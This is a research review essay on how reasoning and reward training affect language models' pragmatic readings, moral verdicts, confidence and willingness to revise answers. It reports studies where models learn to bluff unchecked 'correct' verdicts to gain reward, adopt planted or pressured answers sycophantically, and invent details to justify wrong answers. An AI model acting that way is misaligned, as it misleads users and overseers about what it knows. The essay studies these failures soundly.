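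So reasoning does not make models literal about everything. The difference is probably that "some" and "or" have textbook definitions in logic, which a model can check an answer against. No definition connects being bored at work with wanting a new challenge, so a model can answer only by considering what the speaker meant.

What a model reasons about therefore seems to matter, as well as how long it reasons. Cao and colleagues tested this with prompts, keeping the models' own thinking off or at a minimum. Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the share of errors that were literal readings, while asking about the speaker's state of mind lowered it. Neither prompt improved accuracy in every model, but step-by-step reasoning improved results on short indirect replies by about 4.5 points.

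Kou and colleagues got a similar result by starting the reasoning trace with one sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. Qwen3.5-9B then gave "some" its everyday reading 44.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% with ordinary thinking and 39.7% without thinking. An equally long sentence about careful reasoning raised the rate to only 11.5%. The effect of the sentence about intention was much smaller in Qwen3-8B, where the rate rose from 0.0% to 12.8%.

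Training can also shift what a model reasons about. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3 models write their own questions about implied meaning, and reasoning traces comparing what a speaker said with what they could have said instead. The researchers fine-tuned the models on these traces, then applied GRPO with a reward based on the model's own judgment of whether its answer was right. On one test, literal misreadings fell from 30 to 15, while performance in mathematics hardly changed. When Kou and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version with thinking on, it gave "some" its everyday reading 19.2% of the time, while the original Qwen3-8B never did. Evidently, reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model literal if the reward depends on what speakers mean.

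### A different reading is not always a mistake

Both readings of "some students passed" are legitimate, and the better one depends on what the speaker knows. A teacher who says "some" after marking every paper probably means "not all". If the teacher has marked only three papers, they may not know how the rest did, and the literal reading, "at least one", is safer.

Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios that varied whether the speaker had full knowledge. A panel of annotators judged 24 of them and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything and acceptable whenever the speaker had not. Most models' readings changed little with the speaker's knowledge. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B gave the everyday reading only about four percentage points more often when the speaker had full knowledge. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose gap was 84 points at low effort and 62.5 at high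 effort. More thinking thus made this model somewhat less responsive to the fact that should decide between the readings, which is a better reason for concern than the literal answers.

A literal reading can also make it easier to follow a speaker who withdraws an implication. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) used 46 real remarks in which "some" implies "not all", each followed by a comment that withdraws that implicature. In one, a speaker says that some places charge heavy taxes, then adds that they probably all do now. Turning thinking on reduced Qwen3-14B's recognition of the original implicature from 89.1% to 58.7% of cases. But it increased how often the model lowered its belief in "not all" after the second comment, from 67.4% to 97.8% of cases.

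The high score without thinking is also less impressive than it looks, because two other large models judged every "not all" statement true even when the researchers hid the speaker's remark. They could therefore succeed without understanding the speaker. The test also asked whether an interpretation was "true" or "false", which may lead a model to apply logic.

### When training changes the reading

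If mathematics training were responsible, everyday readings should become rarer once a training program starts rewarding correct answers. Kou and colleagues tested this on checkpoints from several training sequences. The models saw four worked examples, then answered without a reasoning trace. The table gives the percentage of everyday readings of "some" after each stage.

| Training sequence | Base model | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
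|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 75.6 | 39.7 | 53.8 | 32.1 |
| Olmo 3, zero-RL on mathematics | 75.6 | – | – | 78.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 43.6 | 42.3 | 37.2 | 24.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | – | 46.2 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 41.0 | – | – | 43.6 |

The most direct test of the hypothesis, the zero-RL run on mathematics, counts against it. The same kind of training greatly improved Olmo 3's mathematics and more than doubled its use of "wait", but the everyday reading of "some" stayed about the same. The largest drop in that reading in the Olmo 3 sequence came when the model learned to imitate reasoning traces.

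Reinforcement learning may still contribute to the literal reading, however. In the Think sequence, the everyday reading fell from 53.8% after preference tuning to 47.4% at step 100, 41.0% at step 500 and 32.1% at the end. A steady decline like this would be expected if the training were causing it. The everyday reading also fell with RLVR in OLMo 2, from 37.2% to 24.4%. Reinforcement learning may strengthen a literal habit once imitation has introduced it, but not create one from the base model. That could explain both Olmo 3 results, but it fits OLMo 2 less well, because fine-tuning had barely changed that model's reading.

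Tülu 3's drop suggests yet another cause, since it happened entirely during preference tuning and RLVR had no further effect. Imitating reasoning traces also doesn't always make a model more literal. A Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's traces gave the everyday reading 85.9% of the time, about twice as often as the base model that Kou and colleagues compared it with.

The researchers predicted before their main runs that RLVR would introduce the literal shift, and they report mixed results. They also stress that comparing checkpoints gives only correlational evidence, because the stages differ in data as well as method. The percentages for "some" appear to be based on 26 sentences, so the drop during Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning is about six sentences.

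The models in the stage table answered without a reasoning trace, so the table also doesn't show the effect of thinking itself. Kou and colleagues provide some evidence on this from two versions of MiMo-7B. Thinking lowered the everyday reading of "some" by 60.3 points in the fine-tuned version and by 44.9 in the version trained with reinforcement learning, so the effect was already strong without reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating R1, also shows a large effect, although this could come from R1's own RLVR. Cutting off the traces of Olmo 3's mathematics-only model at successive points would show whether it, too, starts with the everyday reading and then moves away from it.

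## Searching for a single correct answer

Even a model that interprets the friend's question correctly still has to determine what kind of answer it allows. If the model treats the padded expenses like a mathematics problem, it will search for a single verdict and present it as settled. Whether that is a mistake depends on how moral questions differ from mathematical ones.

### Three claims about moral answers

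People who say that ethics is unlike mathematics may mean any of three things:

1. A moral question has no single right answer.
2. It has a right answer, but nobody can check it.
3. Reasonable, well-informed people disagree about the answer.

Papers on language models often assert that moral questions have no right answer. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) write in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that moral dilemmas "rarely have a single correct answer". The usual evidence is that people disagree, but people can disagree about a question that has a right answer, as they once did about whether the earth moves.

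Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone accepted it. A realist can add that some moral questions are easy, and that treating them all as open is also a mistake for a model to make.

Pluralists believe there are several basic values, such as loyalty and honesty, none of which reduces to another. Some conclude that when two values conflict, there may be no fact about which matters more, so two incompatible choices can both be reasonable. The philosopher W. D. Ross, also a pluralist, thought instead that people have several basic duties with no fixed ranking, but that one act is still right in each situation, even if nobody can be certain which.

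The hypothesis doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. If there is a right answer that nobody can check, a model has weaker grounds for its verdict than it has for the answer to a sum, and it should be less sure. If informed people disagree, the friend should know that, because her manager and the rest of the team may not see the matter as she does. In either case, a habit learned from graded answers can lead the model to respond badly.

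If a moral question has one right verdict, a model that gives that verdict every time has made no mistake, provided it isn't more confident than is justified. So the fact that a model's verdicts vary less than people's doesn't by itself show bad judgment.

### How a reward turns 60% into 100%

Suppose 60% of people judge an act wrong and 40% do not. A developer picks one person at random and gives the model a reward of 1 if its verdict matches that person's. A model that always says "wrong" scores 0.60 on average. A model that says "wrong" 60% of the time, in proportion to opinion, scores only

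$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

More generally, a model that says "wrong" with probability $s$ scores $0.4 + 0.2s$. The score rises with $s$, so the best strategy is to say "wrong" every time. This would also be true with a majority of 51%.

GRPO would move a model in this direction step by step. As *SanSi* (2026) puts it, a right-or-wrong reward "trains the answer, not the probability". When a group of attempts contains both verdicts, a sampled person who says "wrong" pushes the model towards that verdict exactly as strongly as a person who says the opposite pushes it away. Since six people in ten say "wrong", that verdict tends to become more common until every attempt gives it. If the developer uses the majority vote as the answer key, nothing pushes the model away from "wrong".

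A different reward would favour an honest report of the split. Suppose the model states a probability $q$ that a randomly chosen person will judge the act wrong, and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for "wrong" and 0 otherwise. This penalty is called the Brier score. Its average is

$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2 = 0.24 + (q-0.6)^2$$

which is smallest when $q$ is 0.6. Saying 100% costs 0.40 on average, because each of the people who disagree costs a full point. Saying 50% costs 0.25, and saying 60% costs 0.24. A scoring rule is called proper if, as here, the true probability gets the best average score.

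Training a base model to predict the next word also uses a proper rule, the logarithmic score. If sixty of a hundred comments on an act condemn it, training therefore pushes a base model to reproduce both verdicts in roughly those proportions. Later supervised training can undo this, even without reinforcement learning. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) points out that developers often replace a set of human judgments with the majority label before training, which makes a model falsely confident on ambiguous cases.

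Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two kinds of reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. They prove that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and to state its true probability. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p^2$ on average. If "correct" means matching a random person in the 60/40 case, "wrong" at 60% confidence earns 0.36 and "not wrong" at 40% earns 0.16. The model would still say "wrong" every time, but the reader would learn how divided people are.

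With a logarithmic penalty, a nonsense answer could score higher than a sensible one. Answering "wrong" with 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average, while an answer that nobody could accept, given with 0% confidence, would earn zero. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on factual questions from which they had removed some of the necessary evidence. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.37 with ordinary RLVR and 0.03 with the combined reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six sets of questions outside the training data, ordinary RLVR widened the gap from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46, whereas the combined reward narrowed it to 0.21. Ordinary RLVR therefore increased overconfidence on new subjects too, as the hypothesis requires, but changing the reward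 prevented this.

None of those questions was moral, and the method would not fully transfer to ethics. The Brier score compares a model's confidence with an outcome. If that outcome is a sampled opinion, the model learns to predict opinion, and a moral realist will object that an act does not have a 60% chance of being wrong just because 60% of people condemn it.

### Predicting how people disagree

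The 60/40 example describes what would happen if developers rewarded a model when its moral verdicts matched people's. RLVR on mathematics includes no moral questions, such as ones about padded expenses, so the hypothesis holds only if the habit of searching for a single answer carries over from problems that have one. The study by Ni and colleagues is probably the closest test of this.

Ni and colleagues used three tasks: deciding whether a social media post is hate speech, whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. Treating the three kinds of emotion separately gave five datasets. The models came in five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a chat model that answered directly, the same model reasoning step by step, and a reasoning model. They ran each with and without worked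 examples in the prompt, and obtained the predicted split both by asking for a percentage and by sampling ten answers, for a total of 60 setups.

Asking for a percentage worked much better than sampling. The table shows the average error of those percentages, on a scale from 0 to 1, for contested items, where a third to a half of annotators disagreed with the majority. The prompts contained no worked examples.

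| Judgment | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |
| More helpful reply | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |

On every dataset, reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step. The reasoning models did better in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons on contested items, including comparisons with worked examples. Step-by-step reasoning helped the chat models in 70% of comparisons.

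The comparison with direct answers is less clear. In the table, the reasoning models beat the chat models' direct answers on four of the five datasets, but did worse on four of the five when the prompt included worked examples. On randomly chosen items, where annotators agreed more often, the reasoning models had the smaller error in 62% of comparisons.

All of these errors are large. Between a third and a half of the annotators dissented on every contested item, so a guess of 50% each time would never be off by more than about 0.17. Every average error in the table is larger than that, although the models had no way of knowing that the items were contested. Much of the failure to anticipate disagreement therefore exists without reasoning training.

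A small model fine-tuned on thousands of human labels did much better, with errors between 0.09 and 0.15 on four of the datasets, though it did worse than the large models on hate speech. This fits the rival explanation that models have had too little of the right data.

Other results from the study suggest more directly that reasoning models search for one answer. When Ni and colleagues asked the models for the most common label instead of a percentage, the reasoning models beat the chat models in 62.5% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 considered people's different backgrounds.

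Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely changed their results significantly, so the length of their reasoning does not seem to be the cause. RLVR is only one possible cause, because the reasoning models at four of the five sizes had learned by imitating R1. None of the tasks was strictly a moral judgment. Labeling hate speech comes closest, but the annotators were applying a written definition, which the friend does not have.

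Later work partly supports this. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which long reasoning mainly determined the final answer and did little to improve the predicted split between answers. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of simulated people reached agreement more often than the real groups they imitated. The gap was 34 percentage points for models in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. On a new version of the task, the reasoning-mode groups mostly agreed on a wrong answer.

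But thinking brought the spread of answers closer to the human level in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which had models predict how individual people answered survey questions. For Gemma 4, the spread rose from 83% to 93% of the human figure.

### Paying for a verdict that nobody can check

A checker for moral advice might be able to confirm only some parts of a reply. Bottman and Oblomkov studied what reinforcement learning does in such cases. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short program and decides whether it has a bug. If the model answers "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker tries that input. Such tests can't prove that a program is correct, since it may fail on an input that nobody tried. The model therefore gets a reward for answering "correct" without any check on that answer.

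Let $b$ be the payment for saying "correct". On a program that does have a bug, this verdict is a bluff, and it earns $b$ every time. An honest attempt to show the bug earns $r$ if the failing input works. If that happens with probability $p$, the attempt is worth $pr$ on average. When a GRPO group contains both kinds of answer, training tends to favour the bluff if

$$pr < b$$

Suppose the model finds a working input 70% of the time, and a working input and a bluff each earn a reward of 1. An attempt then earns 0.7 on average, so the model learns to bluff, even though it could usually have found the bug. If the reward for a working input doubles, an attempt earns 1.4 on average, and an honest attempt becomes better than a bluff.

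The rule predicted the outcomes fairly well. One small coding model had a success rate of 73.5% before reinforcement learning. Its honest verdicts on buggy programs collapsed when $pr$ was 0.95 times $b$ but survived when $pr$ was twice $b$. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with $pr$ above $b$ ended in collapse. Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered, because practice raised the success rate before the model stopped making attempts. The threshold also depends on the algorithm. These experiments left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including it would lower the threshold for one of their models.

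Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily caused a different problem. When $pr$ was three times $b$, two coding models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

On a logic task, models that had collapsed into bluffing still represented the difference between the two kinds of problem internally. A probe trained before reinforcement learning could still tell them apart with a score between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Their answers no longer reflected this difference, just as the reasoning traces that contain doubts still end in a definite answer.

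These results apply to ethics only by analogy. A judge model that scores advice might reward a confident "you should report her", which it cannot check. A more careful reply might ask whether the employer allows a flat allowance, and be rewarded only if that turns out to matter. The same arithmetic would then favour the confident verdict. But the experiments used logic, code and school mathematics, where a right answer exists even if the checker can't confirm it, and did not test questions that have no right answer. They also rewarded unchecked verdicts, which ordinary RLVR on mathematics does not do, so they are more useful as a warning about how to train moral judgment than as evidence of transfer.

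### Does RLVR make answers less varied?

If rewarding single answers teaches a general habit, a model's answers should become less varied even on questions it gets no reward for. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found this within mathematics in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They counted how many different final answers a model gave to each problem during reinforcement learning, and compared this with the same number of samples from the starting model. The trained model gave fewer different answers even on problems it had not yet solved. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem on which every attempt fails, so the narrowing must have spread from the problems the model had solved.

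Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied a much wider range of tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and contested topics, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

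| Training sequence | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Olmo 3, zero-RL | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model removed very little variety, while imitating reasoning traces removed most of it. The Instruct model, which started from the Think model's fine-tuned checkpoint, regained some of that variety when trained on a wider range of sources. The everyday reading of "some" followed the same pattern in Olmo 3.

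The 93% figure may make RLVR look better than it is. In this test the zero-RL models solved 50% to 61% of a set of school word problems, and the base model solved 56%. Reinforcement learning had barely improved their mathematics with these prompts, so its side effects may not have had much chance to appear either. RLVR could also have narrowed the Think model's answers indirectly, because that model imitated R1 and another reasoning model.

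On a set of prompts about contested topics and values, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety, one of the largest losses on any task. Turning off its reasoning trace did not restore the variety, so the model was not narrowing its answers by deliberating over each one. Although the Think model's answers to these prompts were similar in meaning, they still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. The Instruct model's answers had converged in their claims as well.

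Losing variety can be an improvement. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that when a model's answers become less spread out, it may have dropped mistakes, redundant wording or valuable alternatives, and a single measure of spread cannot distinguish between them. Where an answer key existed, Karouzos and colleagues separated out the mistakes by comparing only correct answers. About 60% of the loss in variety remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems, where the model had mostly stopped making varied mistakes. Nobody can do the same for the contested topics, because they have no answer key to show which of the lost answers were worth keeping.

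A model trained on single answers also seems to remain able to produce the alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to diagnose patients from brief notes that fitted several illnesses. After ordinary RLVR, when the researchers sampled the model three separate times, only 62% of its diagnoses were distinct. When they asked the same model for three diagnoses in one reply, 99% were distinct, and 67% were on the list of acceptable diagnoses, compared with 62% for the separate samples. Rewarding the model for whole sets of answers raised the acceptable share to 79%. The friend could similarly ask for the best case for reporting her colleague and the best case against.

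### Moral verdicts that are too uniform

Russo and colleagues compared models' moral verdicts with those of large groups of people. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, rewrote the posts to make them harder to recognise, and asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had.

Where people nearly all agreed, the models' verdicts matched theirs closely. Where people were split almost evenly, the share of models' verdicts that called the act acceptable was off by about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's models, which often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time. The models' reasons were narrow too. Ten values, led by personal autonomy, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, while the ten most common values in people's comments made up 35%. (Forum users hear only one side of a story and choose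 which posts to answer, so they are a poor sample of humanity.)

Two of the ten models, o1 and o3-mini, were reasoning models. They did about as well as GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary chat model. If reasoning training caused the uniformity, they should have done worse.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) report a result that counts more strongly against the hypothesis. They gave models 14 choices from an earlier study of people, each between two patients who need the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People chose against the majority 17.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, and 4.4% for R1, its reasoning counterpart. R1's choices were still far more uniform than people's, but less uniform than V3's.

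*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked models and people how likely various everyday conclusions were. The models' answers almost never varied as much as people's. Here too, raising the reasoning effort did not significantly change the models' judgments. These studies provide strong evidence that language models are too uniform, but only weak evidence that RLVR is the cause.

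Comparing one model, asked 60 times, with a crowd may also seem unfair. One person asked the same question 60 times would mostly repeat herself, and nobody would call that a defect. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single model may advise a great many people, so its habits can affect outcomes in a way that one person's cannot. That is a good reason to worry about the influence of a popular model, but a weaker reason to think that the friend, who asks only once, gets bad advice.

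She needs the reply to mention that people disagree, and a model could do that in much the same words every time. Good moral answers may even be less varied than good solutions to mathematics problems, as *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) found for answers that scored highly on the dilemmas in MOREBENCH. A model can therefore score low for variety and still treat both sides fairly.

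Dickerson and colleagues tested more directly whether models will treat a choice as too close to call, by adding the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the scenarios, while the models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded it as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". After fine-tuning on 3,960 human decisions, four smaller models began to choose the coin, but they did not learn which choices people find hard. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had been undecided.

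## Growing commitment to a conclusion

A model that settles on one verdict can still drop it when the friend mentions a new fact, but escalating commitment would make that harder. "Escalating commitment" can mean three things, and a model may do one of them without the others.

### Three meanings and their measures

Suppose the model's first thought about the padded expenses is that the friend should report her colleague. It could then commit itself in any of these ways:

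1. **Rising confidence.** The model grows surer of the verdict as its trace gets longer. Researchers vary how much a model thinks and compare its confidence with how often it is right.
2. **Confirmatory reflection.** Everything the model writes after its first verdict defends that verdict. Researchers find each point in a trace where an answer appears and count how often the answer changes.
3. **Refusal to yield.** The friend replies that the employer agreed to a flat allowance, and the model still tells her to report the colleague. Researchers add a challenge to the prompt and count how often the model changes its answer.

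A model could write ten paragraphs defending its first verdict without becoming more confident in it, then abandon it at the first objection. Defending a first verdict, growing more confident in it and resisting objections therefore need not occur together, and none of them is always a fault. Confirming a correct answer does no harm, confidence should rise if accuracy rises with it, and a model should resist a bad objection.

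### How mathematics could teach it

Suppose a solver is 80% sure that the answer to the seating problem is 3,600, which is odds of 4 to 1. It then tries a second method. If 3,600 is right, the second method gives the same number perhaps 80% of the time. If 3,600 is wrong, the second method would arrive at the same wrong number perhaps 2% of the time. Evidence $E$ changes the odds on a conclusion $C$ as follows:

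$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The last ratio is 0.80/0.02, or 40, so agreement between the methods raises the odds to 160 to 1. The solver can now be more than 99% sure.

A model can nearly always find another argument for reporting the colleague, such as fairness to the employees who claim honestly, and it can find one against reporting her just as easily. If it would find another supporting argument 95% of the time whether or not reporting is the better choice, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many paragraphs it adds. A model that had learned to treat a long, unrefuted derivation as strong support would still become more confident as it added them.

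The weak point in this account is that a long trace in mathematics often means the model got stuck, so a model that learned from its own record might treat length as a warning. Ordinary RLVR also doesn't score stated confidence, so it never directly rewards a model for sounding surer after a longer trace.

### Confidence and the length of the trace

Some models seem to express less confidence after longer reasoning. On two sets of difficult exam questions, *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer traces were associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in R1. The models determined how long their traces were, so hard questions may have caused both the longer traces and the lower confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models became better calibrated the longer they reasoned. But forcing them to continue did not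 reliably improve calibration further, and they rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of unearned confidence. It looked separately at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning, so any rise in confidence was a mistake. On these questions, deeper reasoning worsened calibration by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for a Claude model. But this selection leaves out every question on which more reasoning corrected an error, so it cannot show whether the extra reasoning did harm overall.

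*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a trace that shows such a rise. Answering a factual question at high effort, gpt-oss-20b expressed doubts at first, then invented details that supported one another, and ended up confident in a wrong answer. When the model thought for longer, its eventual wrong answers also tended to appear earlier in its traces and recur more often. For factual questions, as for the friend's question, thinking for longer will not supply information the model lacks.

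The largest reported increases are harder to interpret because they measure how much a model overestimates other people's certainty, not how sure it is of its own answer. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in scientific statements. Its estimates for climate statements were 6 points too high without thinking and 21.3 points too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second set of statements, the overestimate rose from 15.6 to 35.6 points with 320 tokens. Both increases also appeared within a few hundred tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often use.

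Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer an explanation that does not involve mathematics training. A language model generates each word based on the words before it. Once its opening sentences favour a hypothesis, supporting text becomes more likely than contradicting text. The reasoning trace then looks consistent, and the model treats this consistency as evidence. They call this effect "hypothesis lock-in".

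Their own experiment gives the idea little support. They tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 47 trick questions, and its calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.050 and then 0.015 as the budget rose from about 128 to 512 and 2,048 tokens. (They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. The two sets of figures cannot both be right, because this kind of calibration error is never smaller than the average gap.)

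### Defending the first answer

The evidence for confirmatory reflection is stronger, at least in mathematics. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They had a language model mark every line where an answer appeared, and treated the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

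Many of those reflections confirmed answers that were already right, as a careful check should. How often a model corrects a wrong answer is a better measure of commitment. In models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, the next answer after a wrong one was correct only about 4% to 6% of the time. Filling the training data with examples of successful corrections did not raise that figure. The models may have been committed to their wrong answers, but they may simply have been unable to solve those problems.

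Reflection was also more common on easy problems than on hard ones. A model that reconsidered its answers because it had doubts should reflect more on the hard ones. Much of the checking therefore looks routine, and routine checking would make moral advice longer without making it more reliable.

Nobody seems to have made the same count for moral questions. The closest substitute is a measure from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. A reasoner who responds properly to evidence cannot predict which way its own belief will move. If it expected to be surer tomorrow, it should already be surer today. The researchers had another model read the beginning and end of each piece of reasoning and rate the belief expressed there from 0 to 1. They then fitted

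$$b_{\text{end}} - b_{\text{start}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{start}} + \epsilon$$

where $M$, the Martingale score, shows how far the starting belief predicts the change. With an $M$ of 0.2, a model that starts at 80% moves, on average, 6 points further upward than one that starts at 50%. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned.

The questions included forecasts of events, decisions about academic papers, and opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Entrenchment was widespread in all three areas and across model families. In forecasting, where the outcome eventually became known, it was also associated with lower accuracy. One weakness of the score is that it will be positive for a model that starts with cautious wording and ends with a plain statement, even if the model's first leaning was sound.

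These results give little reason to attribute entrenchment to reasoning training, since GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, was among the models most prone to it. Forecasting was among the areas most affected, so the problem extends beyond questions of value.

A different kind of rigidity appears in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, which tested 13 models on six classic dilemmas. About 86% of the responses reached the top two stages of Kohlberg's scale, compared with roughly 20% of people. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a story about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. The models seem to argue about morals in the same way whatever the case.

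This fits the idea that a model can always produce another respectable argument, but it is little evidence of commitment. The scale rates the kind of reason a model gives, and the same kind of reason could support either choice. A verdict that stayed the same while the model cited different ethical theories for it would be better evidence. The results also do not point to reasoning training as the cause. The type of training had no significant overall effect on the scores, and large reasoning models, including R1, had the smallest gaps between the argument they gave and the action they chose.

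Models do not always stick with their first answer. Qwen3-8B, for example, often abandoned the everyday reading of "some" partway through its reasoning. Models may be most likely to stick with an answer when they have already written it out in full, as in the mathematics study.

### Yielding to an objection

Psychologists call it "escalation of commitment" when people keep funding a failing project because they chose it. In a classic experiment, participants fund one of two divisions of a company, learn how it performed, and then divide a second sum between the two. They give a failing division more money when they picked it themselves.

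In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) repeated this with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. When the division it had chosen did badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million, compared with $14.41 million when the division did well. A failing division that a predecessor had chosen got slightly more, $5.18 million, so the model did not favor its own failing choice.

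o4-mini did persist in other settings. When two copies discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. In another test, o4-mini played an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades and whose stock options depended on it. The model gave that division an average of 69% of the money. But this prompt included selfish reasons to persist, and the model had made no earlier choice to defend.

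Debates also seem to make models more confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the average model put its chance of winning at 73% at the start and 83% by the end, although only one side can win. Even when models knew they were debating an identical copy and had a 50% chance of winning, their estimates rose to 57%. Arguing for an assigned side probably raises confidence more than giving advice would.

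In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then told each model that it had previously given an answer it did not in fact favour. GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 90% of the time, compared with 29% when the prompt attributed it to "some people". The newer GPT-5.4 adopted its supposed earlier answer only 12% of the time. When a model adopted a planted answer, the researchers gave it an argument for its original view. Seven of the eight models still kept the planted answer in 26% to 47% of cases, and an older Qwen model kept it in 86%.

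A false record of an earlier answer can thus create commitment without any reasoning, but one counterargument usually undoes it. The models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards a view one or two points from their own on the scale, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one at least four points away. Differences in argument quality explained little of this gap. Resistance to distant views could make a model dismiss a good objection because accepting it would require a large change. But Wang and Koch did not vary reasoning or training, so their study cannot show whether RLVR contributes.

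Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, varied how much models reasoned, and some of their results are the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning made models refuse to yield. They added a note to each question claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most other people favoured one of two options. When the note said that experts favoured the other option, GPT-4o abandoned moral answers that matched the answer key about 10% of the time without reasoning, 32% with a sentence or two of reasoning, and 56% with unrestricted reasoning on a subset of the questions. GPT-4o was not trained as a reasoning model, so these results show the effect of writing out reasons, not of RLVR.

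Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) mostly found the opposite in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*. They inserted a user's or a professor's opinion into factual questions and into questions without a fixed answer, including 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. Asking the models to reason generally made them less likely to adopt the suggested answer. The table gives some results from both studies, as the percentage of initially correct answers that models abandoned under misleading pressure. That pressure came from experts or a majority in the first study and from a professor in the second.

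| Model and questions | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, moral (Kim and Flanigan) | 13.1 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, moral (Kim and Flanigan) | 68.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moral (Kim and Flanigan) | 38.2 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual (Feng and colleagues) | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, factual (Feng and colleagues) | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| o3-mini, factual (Feng and colleagues) | 21.8 | 11.6 |

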